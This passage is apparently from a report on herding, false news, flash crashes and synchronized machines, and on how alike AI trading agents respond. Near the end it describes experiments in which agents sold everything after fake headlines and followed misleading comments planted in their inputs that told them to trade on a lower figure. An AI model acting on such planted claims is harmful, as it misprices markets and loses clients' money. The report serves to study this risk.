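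The pattern of trades suggests that traders believed the tweet. Baldauf and Mollner could measure the price change of 2,113 securities in Toronto, of which 489 fell, 219 rose and the rest did not move. Bank shares tended to fall and mining shares to rise. In New York, the price of oil dropped and investors moved money into government bonds, Associated Press (2013) reported that day. Traders seem to have worked out what an attack would mean for each investment, which they would not have needed to do if the tweet had been only a cue to sell.

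It is less clear who traded first. Programs had been able to read tweets since 2009, but Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex thinks people probably sold first and programs designed to follow the market then joined in (Gandel 2013, *Tweet Retreat*). He found that the first high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. A program reading the tweet directly would have taken milliseconds. If Hunsader is right, the programs were responding mainly to falling prices rather than to the tweet.

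That argument depends on clocks that may not be exactly synchronized. Baldauf and Mollner were unsure how Toronto's timestamps lined up with Twitter's, so they began measuring the reaction ten seconds before the tweet's official time. Trading firms also keep their programs secret, which makes it hard to establish cause.

The false report of April 7, 2025 pushed prices up instead of down. At about 8:30 AM, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Hassett said only that the president would decide. According to a timeline by the American public radio network NPR, a little-known account on the social network X posted at about 10:11 that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. An account with more than 850,000 followers repeated this about two minutes later. The television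 channel CNBC then showed it in a banner, and the news agency Reuters copied CNBC.

The S&P 500 had opened 4.7% down but climbed to 3.4% up, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. It gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41 after the White House denied the report. Prices kept swinging for the rest of the day, which Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) attributes partly to Trump's openness to talks with other countries. The index closed 0.2% down.

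The ten-minute surge began three minutes before the first known post. The index may already have been rising for other reasons, or the rumour may have been circulating privately. The person behind the account claimed the information came from "trading desks" but would not say more.

Rising prices also helped to spread the rumour by drawing journalists' attention to it. CNBC told NBC News that it had aired the banner while "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time". The coverage then gave more investors a reason to buy. Programs that read both news and prices could mistake the coverage and the price rise for independent evidence.

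### Why believed false news is not a sunspot

The traders' response to these three false reports was apparently not a sunspot equilibrium, even though the reports might seem to count as extrinsic signals because they had no real bearing on payoffs. In a sunspot equilibrium, agents act on a signal even if they know that it is irrelevant to everything except the others' behaviour. Most of these traders apparently believed that United was bankrupt, that the White House had been bombed, or that a pause was planned, so each had a reason to trade regardless of what others did, just as with accurate news.

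Some traders probably did consider what the others would do. Suppose a trader thinks the United story has only a 10% chance of being true, and a share is worth $12 if it is false and $1 if it is true. The share is then worth $10.90 to this trader, who should hold it if the price has fallen to $9. But a trader who expects the price to reach $3 before the story is corrected can gain by selling at $9 and buying back later. Carrier Management (2013), a trade publication, describes a similar problem for firms that search Twitter for trading ideas. If they had missed the White House tweet, their clients would have been left behind as prices fell, even though the tweet was false.

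This kind of trading meets one condition for coordination, because the best action depends on what others will do. The first tariff post encouraged it by combining a claim about tariffs with a prediction about other traders. According to PolitiFact, the post ended with "Mother of all squeezes incoming". In a squeeze, rising prices force traders who have bet on a fall to buy, which pushes prices up further. These cases still differ from a sunspot, which works even if nobody thinks it is relevant, because the doubters were betting on the reactions of people who believed the news.

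A denial should therefore stop the selling in United's case but not the withdrawals in the fund's. Traders who learned that United was solvent no longer had a reason to sell. The fund's ten agents already knew that the storm had not affected the fund, so telling them would change nothing. Each agent would need a reason to believe that the others would now stay.

To measure how much of each price move came from traders' expectations about each other, researchers would need to know how many traders believed the reports and how many traded only because they expected others to believe them.

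### The flash crash of 2010

The official account of the flash crash of May 6, 2010 comes from a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. That afternoon, prices were already unusually volatile and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 PM Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

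*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) points out that this rule created a loop in which the program's sales increased the trading volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster. For example, suppose each contract it sold changed hands five times within a minute, including the first sale. Selling 1,000 contracts would add 5,000 to the volume, and 9% of that is another 450 contracts to sell in the next minute. If contracts changed hands more than 11 times, the program's sales would grow every minute even if nobody else had a new reason to trade.

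By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same 13 minutes, investors reducing their holdings sold a net 80,000 or so, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. That left a gap of about 30,000 contracts. The firms that normally fill such gaps hold few contracts, and only briefly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 busiest of these firms, which they call High Frequency Traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Slower market makers held no more than 1,500. Other traders filled most of the gap, and many of them probably bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

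By 2:45:28, traders were offering to buy less than 1% as many contracts as they had been that morning. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds. E-mini prices stabilised and began to recover, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to where they had started. But many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of them came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, put the value that briefly disappeared at nearly $1 trillion.

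Researchers still disagree about the cause. Nanex argued that none of the mutual fund company's orders would execute immediately at the going price, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of them would. They also suggest that the usual link between E-mini prices and a large fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Another study found abnormal trading patterns in the hours before the crash, so the market may have been fragile before the program started.

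The crash could have involved coordination if firms stopped buying because they expected other firms to stop. A firm that keeps buying while its competitors withdraw has to absorb all the selling, so its best choice depends on theirs. The regulators warned of something similar in a passage of their report reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). Many firms have their own rules for pausing when market signals look dangerous, and if enough of them pause at once, buyers disappear. But firms with such rules can all withdraw without predicting what the others will do, because the same fall in prices crosses all their limits.

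Kirilenko and colleagues' data fit fixed trading rules better than a change in expectations, at least for the fastest firms. The High Frequency Traders' purchases and sales had the same relationship to price changes during the crash as on the three previous days. They aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, while prices were falling further, but this was consistent with their usual habit of keeping their holdings small. The slower market makers did change their behaviour, although the data don't show why.

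### How a fall in prices feeds on itself

Unlike a storm headline, a price is never extrinsic, because it is what a trader pays or receives. Trades also move prices, so if many programs sell when prices fall, each round of sales lowers prices further and triggers the next round.

The programs don't have to choose between equilibria in this process, because any given set of rules leads to only one outcome, and they would follow the same rules whatever they were told about one another. Suppose some bad news lowers a price by 1%, and every 1% fall leads programs to sell enough to lower it by another 0.5%. The successive falls of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to 2%. If each 1% fall causes a further fall of *g*%, an initial fall of 1% grows to a total of 1/(1 − *g*)%, provided that *g* is less than 1. With *g* at 0.8, the total is 5%. If *g* is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until the programs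 have nothing left to sell or buyers step in.

Automatic selling of this kind drove the cryptocurrency liquidations of October 2025. Many cryptocurrency traders use perpetual futures, which let them bet on prices around the clock with no expiry date. These contracts account for about 90% of trading in cryptocurrency derivatives, according to a JP Morgan study cited by the blog Streetwise Professor. Many exchanges automatically close a position when the trader's deposit becomes too small to cover possible losses. For example, suppose a trader deposits $10 to hold a position worth $100, and the exchange sells it if the deposit shrinks to $5. A 5% fall in price would force a sale. That sale could push the price down by another 1%, which might force the sale of another position.

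The exchange's program sells regardless of what other traders are likely to do, so the sale is not coordination. But the program depends on a price feed, and a falsely low price in the feed would force sales just as a real fall would. The error would have the same effect as a false report that everyone believed, except that traders would have no chance to doubt it.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives two examples of this problem in markets from long before AI agents. In October 1987, investors held $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance" formulas that called for selling as prices fell. In August 2007, investment funds that had used similar mathematical methods to choose similar shares all sold them at the same time.

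Kohli also simulates a market in which AI agents manage many clients' portfolios. The agents get their assessments of shares from a small number of models, and some follow rules to sell when prices become volatile or a client has lost more than 15%. The worst market-wide losses did not increase when more clients relied on the same model, because agents acting on the models' assessments mostly moved money from one share to another. But these losses grew by about 40% each time the agents' portion of the market doubled. They were also 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a conventional automated adviser that used the same assessments but reviewed each client only about once a month.

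In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. Kohli built the selling rules into the agents, so the result shows what such rules could do but doesn't measure how many real agents follow them. It does suggest that sharing rules for reacting to prices matters more for a market-wide fall than sharing a model.

Expectations can still make a price loop worse. A trader who knows the price at which other people's positions will close may sell before the price reaches that level, pushing it closer. Unlike the exchange's program, the trader is predicting what others will do, but both sales look the same in the price record.

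### Have AI agents taken part in a crash?

Nobody has yet shown that agents based on language models caused or deepened a real crash. The Bank of England warned in 2026 that such agents could trigger one, according to Wang and Saxena. In June, Democrats on a US House committee asked regulators about "herding behavior" by trading agents.

The closest evidence comes from Wang and Saxena's own simulations, which gave three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a share position to manage. All three sold the whole position after seeing a fake headline. They did the same after seeing a fake press release from 2000 that had cost Emulex, a real technology company, $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes.

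Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived at about the same time. In a separate test without fake news, they simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010. Adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell increased the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%.

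The first test uses a false report that the agents believe, as in the United case, and the second uses a price feedback loop, as in 2010. Neither requires the agents to predict one another. Both depend on the agents' size relative to the rest of the market, so 400 simulated agents do not correspond to any particular number of real accounts.

### What does a fast reversal prove?

A fast reversal is good evidence that no lasting change in value justified the original move. It does not identify what did cause the move, because believed false news, a price loop and a sunspot can all produce one. What happened around the turning point is often more informative than the speed of the recovery:

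| Episode | Time from turning point to near-complete reversal | What happened around the turning point |
|---|---|---|
| United Airlines, 2008 | 90 minutes, then several days for the rest | No public denial until 16 minutes later |
| Flash crash, 2010 | 23 minutes | A five-second pause in futures trading |
| White House tweet, 2013 | About 2 minutes | Journalists reported the hack |
| Tariff headline, 2025 | 23 minutes | A website questioned the source, and the White House later denied the report |

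The 2013 case is the clearest. Prices turned at almost the same moment as journalists exposed the hoax, as would happen if traders had believed the tweet and then stopped believing it. The tariff case is similar but less precise, with the index beginning to fall about four minutes after a market news site warned at 10:14 that the headline's source was unclear.

In 2010 there was no news story to deny, and prices began to rise after a trading pause that gave traders no new information about the companies in the index. This is consistent with a temporary shortage of buyers. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, so its selling alone was not enough to keep prices down. But a pause could also give firms a shared moment to return, ending a panic in which each had stopped buying because it expected the others to stop. The reversal is therefore compatible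 with coordination but isn't evidence for it.

People can lose money even when prices recover. Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said in *Meltdown Moments* (2013) that high-frequency traders had probably profited both when prices fell after the White House tweet and when they recovered. Others sold near the bottom and could not buy back in time.

A slow reversal also does not rule out a sunspot. Shares recover quickly because anyone who thinks the price is too low can buy. If all ten agents leave the fund after a storm headline, nobody outside can profit by reversing their decision, and the agents stay out until they can choose again.

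## What happens when many machines act on the same clock?

Headlines and prices nearly always contain some information about value, so it is hard to tell whether traders are responding to that information or to one another. A clock time usually tells traders nothing about value. The agents in the ten-agent fund learn nothing about the fund when the clock reaches nine, so a rush of withdrawals at that time would need another explanation.

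Many machines may act at nine because they share a default start time, or because each expects the others to act then. The clock is a coordination signal only in the second case, but either can overload a server or a power line.

### Routers that fell into step

Some machines drift into acting together even if they start at different times. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) describes this in routers, which direct network traffic and regularly send one another updates about the available routes. In 1988, the routers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory each sent an update every two minutes. Within hours of recovering from a failure, they were all sending at the same moment.

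The routers synchronized because each one restarted its timer only after it had sent its own update and processed any that arrived in the meantime. Suppose each update takes 0.11 seconds to handle, and router B's timer goes off while router A is still preparing its update. Each router now has two updates to handle. Both finish 0.22 seconds after A began and restart their timers at that moment, so the timers go off together in the next round.

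Once some routers are in step, the group absorbs others. Ten routers in step must handle ten updates before they restart their timers, so their cycle is about a second longer than a lone router's. The group runs a little later each round until it overlaps with another router, which joins it. Larger groups drift faster, so they absorb other routers more quickly.

Floyd and Jacobson simulated 20 routers with intervals that averaged 121 seconds and varied at random by up to 0.1 seconds either way. In one run, all 20 synchronized within about a day. In another, small groups formed but kept breaking up. Adding a single router could turn a network that was almost never synchronized into one that almost always was.

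Random variation breaks up a group when one router's timer goes off early enough for that router to finish its own update before it hears from the others. The amount of variation needed depends mainly on how long a router takes to handle an update, not on the interval between updates. Variation of ten times the handling time, or 1.1 seconds either way for the simulated routers, broke up groups quickly under a wide range of conditions. Routers at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto took about 0.3 seconds to handle an update, and Floyd and Jacobson calculated that those routers needed at least a second of random variation.

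The routers' synchronization is purely mechanical, since no router predicts what the others will do or gains by matching them. It happens only if one machine's work can delay another's timer. AI agents that start at fixed clock times don't delay one another's timers, so they cannot drift into step this way. But if they start in step, they will stay in step, because nothing separates them.

An outage can also synchronize machines. In an early version of Sprite, an operating system, computers checked a shared file server every 30 seconds. When the server came back after a failure, many of them ran their recovery procedures at the same time, which delayed the recovery. Suppose AI agents call a server once an hour, at evenly spread times, and the server fails for ten minutes. About a sixth of the agents will be waiting when it returns. If those agents restart their timers then, they will all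 call at the same time again an hour later.

### Jobs, cars and solar panels with the same settings

Machines more often act together because they follow the same outside reference. Floyd and Jacobson cite measurements of network traffic that peaked on the hour and half-hour, and of several users who fetched the latest weather map from Colorado every hour on the hour. These users gained nothing from fetching the map at the same time, and each might have downloaded it faster at seven minutes past.

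A price can create such a peak, as it has with electric cars. In San Diego, electricity was cheapest between midnight and 5 AM, and drivers could set their cars to wait for the lower rate. Charging rose sharply after midnight, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of pricing in a field experiment. The pricing moved charging out of the busy hours but created new and larger "shadow peaks" of simultaneous charging, which overloaded local equipment more often. Managing the charging times centrally solved the problem.

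The low price gives every driver a reason to charge at night whatever the others do, so the shift to night-time is a shared response to real information. But the price gives nobody a reason to start at midnight instead of at two. Suppose ten cars on a street each need two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. Together they draw 70 kilowatts if they all start at midnight, but only 28 if they spread the charging evenly over the five cheap hours. The drivers pay the same either way, so they have no financial reason to spread out.

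German solar panels all responded to the same grid frequency rather than the same clock. The European grid runs at 50 cycles per second, or 50 Hz, and the frequency rises when generators produce more power than people use. Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys writes that rules from 2005 and 2006 required generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was harmless while solar power was negligible. By 2012, about 14,000 megawatts of German capacity would have switched off at that frequency, according to ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012), a report by the association of European grid operators. The reserve for the whole European grid could cover a sudden loss of only about 3,000 megawatts, according to BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry.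 On a sunny day, a small surplus of power could therefore have led to a shortage much larger than the reserve could cover.

The danger arose mostly in emergencies, since ordinary disturbances raised the frequency by no more than about 0.15 Hz. In November 2006, the grid split into three parts and the frequency in one of them passed 50.2 Hz. Wind farms disconnected and reconnected without control, and some areas came close to collapse. ENTSO-E concluded that, with the solar capacity of 2012, the same event would have caused a total blackout. Germany ordered network operators to change the settings on existing panels, and they had changed about 200,000 installations by August 2014, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014).

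Each panel's response made sense by itself, because switching off reduces a surplus. The problem was that so many panels had the same threshold. ENTSO-E expected that if the frequency rose slowly, small differences in how the devices measured it and how fast they reacted would spread out the disconnections. In Spain, large renewable plants were deliberately set to disconnect at a range of frequencies.

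### Do traders choose round times because others do?

Traders, unlike drivers, can benefit from acting at the same time as others. A share is easier to buy when many people are selling. Suppose ten traders each need to make one trade today. A trade costs 10 cents if a trader is alone in the market, and 1 cent less for every other trader present. If nine trade at 10:00, the tenth pays 1 cent by joining them and 10 cents by trading at 10:07. If the nine trade at 10:07 instead, the tenth does best to trade then too. Any minute can be an equilibrium, but a round time is easier for everyone to guess.

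Trading bunches at round times. *The Quarter-Hour Effect* (Kim and Hansen, 2026) examined six cryptocurrency futures on Binance, the largest exchange for such contracts, from January 2021 to October 2024. The first ten seconds of quarter-hours had about 26% more trades and 32% more volume by value than the first ten seconds of ordinary minutes, and prices moved 26% more.

Programs probably cause much of this. People tend to trade in round amounts, such as exactly one bitcoin, more often than programs do. The share of trades in round amounts fell during the bursts, and fell most at the top of the hour. Large orders from institutions could also lower that share, so Kim and Hansen say the pattern is consistent with scheduled programs but doesn't prove they caused it.

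The bursts could easily come from a shared data format. Exchanges and charting software commonly divide price histories into blocks of one, five or fifteen minutes. Programs that recalculate their strategies whenever a 15-minute block ends will all act at the quarter-hour.

If traders gathered at round times to save money, trading should be cheaper then. Three studies of other markets found no such saving:

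- Broussard and Nikiforov (2014), in *Intraday periodicity in algorithmic trading*, found that trading rose by about 20% every five or ten minutes, with no significant change in costs. They favour programmers' preference for round times as the explanation.
- Muravyev and Picard (2022), in *Does trade clustering reduce trading costs?*, looked at share trading within each second, which is heaviest in the first tenth. The clustering made prices more volatile but had no significant effect on how easy it was to trade. They suggest that the programs run in loops that start at round times.
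- Chen, Chan and Chang (2022) found that trading in 25 currency pairs surged at the start of each minute, when it was harder than usual to trade without moving the price.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that traders choose round times because other traders are there. In the ten-trader example, the low cost of trading at 10:00 keeps everyone there. Without it, a trader who moved to 10:07 would lose nothing.

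The programs on Binance tended to trade in the same direction as well as at the same time. If buyers dominated the opening seconds of one quarter-hour, they were more likely to dominate those of later quarter-hours. The pattern was much weaker when Kim and Hansen tested arbitrary times with the same spacing, such as 2, 17, 32 and 47 minutes past the hour. Common indicators based on past prices and volumes also helped to predict price moves at the quarter-hour. This suggests that many programs were responding to similar indicators in similar ways, although one large trader splitting an order into pieces could produce some of the same pattern.

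When a coincidence of settings produces bursts that recur reliably, traders can learn to expect them and have reason to use them as a signal. Kim and Hansen point out that firms offering to buy and sell could adjust their prices just before each quarter-hour, and that scheduled traders could time their orders to suit the expected price move or randomize the timing to be less predictable. These traders would be responding to what they expect others to do at a certain time, even though the bursts began because of a data format.

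### The four o'clock fix

Currency traders have a stronger reason to trade at the same time of day. At 4 PM in London, a data company calculates a reference exchange rate, known as the fix, from trades in a five-minute window. Major share indices use this rate to convert foreign prices, so a fund that tracks one of these indices risks deviating from it if it trades currency at any other time.

Trading is very concentrated in this window. *Fixing the Fix?* (Evans, O'Neill and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the British financial regulator, studied one of the main trading platforms. In 2017, pound-dollar trading in the five minutes around the fix was 29% of the total for the two hours from noon to 2 PM, or about seven times as much per minute.

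The fix also changes prices. Krohn, Mueller and Whelan (2022), in *Foreign Exchange Fixings and Returns Around the Clock*, studied currency prices from 1999 to 2019 and found that the dollar tended to rise before the daily fixes in Tokyo, Frankfurt and London, then fall afterwards. They separated the effect of the fix from that of the time of day by looking at Japanese holidays, when there is no Tokyo fix. On the 304 holidays in their data that were normal trading days elsewhere, they found no significant pattern around the usual time. The European patterns likewise appeared only after the London and Frankfurt fixes became established.

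So 9:55 in Tokyo has little effect by itself, although Japanese customers are also less likely to trade on a holiday. A published price gives traders a reason to care about that minute. An index fund would have that reason even if nobody else traded then, so its timing is partly a shared response to a rule. But other traders use the fix because it is easy to trade at, and it is easy partly because so many others use it. Evans and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which more traders make a benchmark more useful, which attracts still more traders.

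Trading volume at the fix stayed roughly constant after news broke in 2013 that major banks had colluded to rig it. We would expect this if each trader stayed because the others did, though index funds also stayed because they still needed the official rate.

It is less clear that trading at the fix is cheap. Evans and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices at the fix narrowed after 2013, then widened after the window grew from one minute to five in 2015. They also cite a broker who argues that the fix is one of the most volatile times of day to trade, and so costly for fund managers. Fast trading programs did 14% of the trading at the fix, compared with 30% around midday, so banks and their customers do most of the trading at four o'clock.

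The fix is the best example here of a clock time that attracts traders partly because other traders will be there. But companies and central banks created the fixes deliberately and announced their times in advance.

### AI agents on a schedule

The clearest shared clock time for AI agents is a default, such as the 9 AM local start for Claude Code's daily tasks. Anthropic shifts run times, which suggests that it expects users' schedules to coincide, but not that any agent chooses 9 AM because other agents do.

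Local time also separates agents by time zone, so an agent in Los Angeles with the default setting runs three hours after one in New York. But the New York Stock Exchange opens at the same moment for everyone. If many Robinhood customers set the planned Loops feature to run at the opening bell, their agents would read the same prices and news within the same minute. An agent that uses 15-minute price blocks could also join the quarter-hour bursts, even if its user never thought about timing. Kim and Hansen's data end in 2024 and don't identify traders, so they cannot show whether agents based on language models already contribute to these bursts.

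This bunching is a risk to prices mainly when the agents also trade in the same direction. If half buy and half sell, a shared start time may even make it easier for them to trade with one another.

### Can AI agents coordinate through elapsed time alone?

*Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, November 2026) tested whether AI models can use time to work out what a partner will do. It used a version of the card game The Mind, in which two players each hold cards numbered between 1 and 100 and must together play them all in ascending order. They can't communicate or take turns. Each player plays a card when it seems to be the lowest one left.

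Suppose the last card was 40, your lowest card is 50, and both players wait half a second for each number in the gap. You would play after five seconds. If your partner held 46, they would have played it after three, so after four seconds of silence you can infer that your partner probably has nothing below 48. A player who reasons this way can sometimes play before the five seconds are up.

The researchers paired 150 people with five simple programs. Two programs waited for a time proportional to the gap, and two treated silence as evidence about the partner's cards. One program of each kind adjusted its speed to its partner's, and the fifth program played at random. Three AI agents, based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra, played in real time on the same screens as the people. Ten language models played a text version, in which the researchers told them how much time had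 passed and asked whether to wait or play.

People and AI models generally did best with partners that treated silence as evidence. The larger models' own play also mostly fit that strategy, while the smaller models mostly played as if at random. Some text models got more cards right than people in less time, but their time was simulated, so the speeds are not directly comparable. The agents that played in real time could match people's accuracy but took much longer.

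Yang and colleagues conclude that people adapted to their partners and the models did not. They compared how often players put down a card too early in the first and last thirds of their cards, when playing with the programs that adjusted their speed:

| Player and partner | Errors in first third | Errors in last third |
|---|---|---|
| People, with a proportional partner | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| GPT-6, with a proportional partner | 9.5% | 9.4% |
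| People, with a partner that used silence as evidence | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6, with a partner that used silence as evidence | 10.0% | 7.2% |

The results with the proportional partner support the conclusion that people adapt more than GPT-6. With the other partner, however, GPT-6's error rate fell by 28%, about the same proportion as people's, and GPT-6 made fewer errors from the start. People also improved more consistently across all five partners, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

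The study shows that some models can form useful expectations about when a partner will act, which is part of what an agent would need to coordinate on a clock time. But elapsed time in The Mind is more like a message than a public signal. A player's silence depends on its cards, so it reveals something only that player knows, whereas nine o'clock arrives regardless of anyone's cards. The players also share a goal and know that timing matters, and the programs followed fixed rules, so these games do not show whether two unfamiliar AI agents would settle on a common rhythm.

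Some models also played at very different times when the researchers described time in quarter-second updates instead of one-second updates. They seemed to respond partly to how often they had been asked to wait, rather than how long they had waited. An agent that checks a market every minute might therefore draw different conclusions from the same quiet afternoon than one that checks every hour.

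## How similarly do language models respond to the same input?

Agents that all start at nine and read the same feed will act alike only if their models interpret it similarly. Similar responses could empty the ten-agent fund without any coordination, and could also make it easier for agents to predict one another.

### Why similar responses do not average out

Suppose each of the ten agents misreads the fund's accounts on one day in ten and withdraws by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, at least four agents withdraw on about 1.3% of days. If the agents always make the mistake on the same days, all ten withdraw on 10% of days. Both cases average one mistaken withdrawal a day, but a ruinous number on the same day is about eight times as likely when the agents make the mistake together.

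Researchers measure this similarity with *c*, the average correlation between pairs of agents. It is 0 if the agents' actions are unrelated and 1 if they always vary together. Let *v* be the variance of one agent's action and *N* the number of agents. The variance of their average action is then

(1 − c)v/N + cv

The variance of the average error of N agents is the sum of N variances of v and N(N − 1) covariances of cv, divided by N², where c is the correlation between any two agents' errors. Adding agents shrinks the contribution of the variances, but the covariances keep the total from falling below cv. For example, suppose each agent's order is typically $100 too large or too small. The average error of 100 agents is typically $10 if their errors are uncorrelated and $51 if c is 0.25. In the second case, even 10,000 agents would only reduce it to $50.

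Another way to express this is the effective number of independent agents, which is the number of unrelated agents whose average would vary as much:

N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. The effective number can never exceed 1/c, however many agents there are:

| Average correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
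|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both formulas measure only how much the agents' average varies. If all ten agents left the fund by mistake every day, that average would not vary, so neither formula would reflect the error.

### What are ten copies of a model worth?

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that ten copies of a language model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Each copy chose between a right and a wrong answer to each of 50 questions about common misconceptions. Putting 1.4 and N = 10 into the formula gives a correlation of about 0.68, which matches the average the researchers measured directly across four small models whose copies answered separately.

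When ten copies of a language model bet against one another in a simulated prediction market, the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time. Adding copies did not help because 40 copies were equivalent to about 1.5 forecasters.

Much of the similarity seems to come from a late stage of training, in which a model learns to favour answers that people prefer. When Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this stage, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. Similarity also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54.

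Different models respond less similarly than copies of the same model, but their responses are still substantially correlated. The average correlation between Begin and colleagues' four models was 0.40, which would make ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports almost the same correlation among nine models that judged about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average.

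These correlations do not mean that the models influence one another. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that copies answering separately have correlated errors because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in the easier half of a set and a 10% chance for each in the harder half. Over the whole set, the correlation between copies is 0.64, and ten copies are worth about 1.5 independent ones. But on any particular question the copies answer independently, so one copy's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The German solar panels similarly switched off together because they shared a threshold, without reacting to one another.

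The choice of questions also affects the result. Begin and colleagues note that a test built around misconceptions may inflate the correlation, because models learn the same misconceptions from similar text.

Similarity can be even greater when models give investment advice. Zhang (2026, *Unanimously Bullish*) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on the shares of 24 large American companies, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same share, all three calls were "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, while three independent models of the same accuracy would be expected to reach 64.9%.

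The models' optimism is almost enough by itself to produce this correlation. If three models always say "buy", they are all right when a share rises and all wrong when it falls. The models also differed more than the days when they all agreed suggest, because the figures leave out days when a model recommended holding a share, and 27.5% of DeepSeek's recommendations were to sell. A constant preference for buying could push prices up, but it would not make agents trade together after a particular headline.

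### Do more capable models act more alike?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for similarities in models' trades beyond what competence would explain, since two competent traders may both buy an underpriced share. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's trades over five attempts at each scenario, subtracted the part that the price gap explained, and compared what was left between models.

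The remainders were correlated, and more so between models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Two models from the same developer were not significantly more alike than two from different developers. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging more models could not reduce this below 0.010. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so averaging even an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

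The evidence for a link with capability comes from 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so it is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would be. Few of the pairs shared a developer, so an effect of the developer is hard to detect. The remainders also include responses to price trends and analysts' views, some of which could be sensible reactions to shared information. Averaging five attempts removed some of the random variation that would make real agents' responses differ.

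Larger studies also suggest that capable models make similar mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite one study in which more than 350 models agreed on about 60% of incorrect answers, and another in which agreement increased with capability. The first study attributes the agreement to shared architectures, so the developer may matter more than Ross and colleagues' data suggest. Using the same model clearly matters, since Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models.

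Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single share. Each market mixed traders that bought and sold at random with agents that all used the same model. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the agents received a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. The price stayed closer to the true value as agents replaced random traders. With only agents trading, the average gap between price and true value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. Similar responses were therefore useful when the shared information was good.

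The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's input in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. In markets made up only of agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the error with random traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments only 68% of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

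The agents apparently believed a false claim, as traders did in the United Airlines case. The test was severe, because real feeds rarely contain eight unanimous comments that include instructions on how to trade. All the agents in a market used the same model and read the same comments, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model and the comments each contributed to the response. But agents can respond this way without sharing a model, since the three models that sold everything after a fake headline in Wang and Saxena's test came from different companies.

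### Do models match or differ when it pays?

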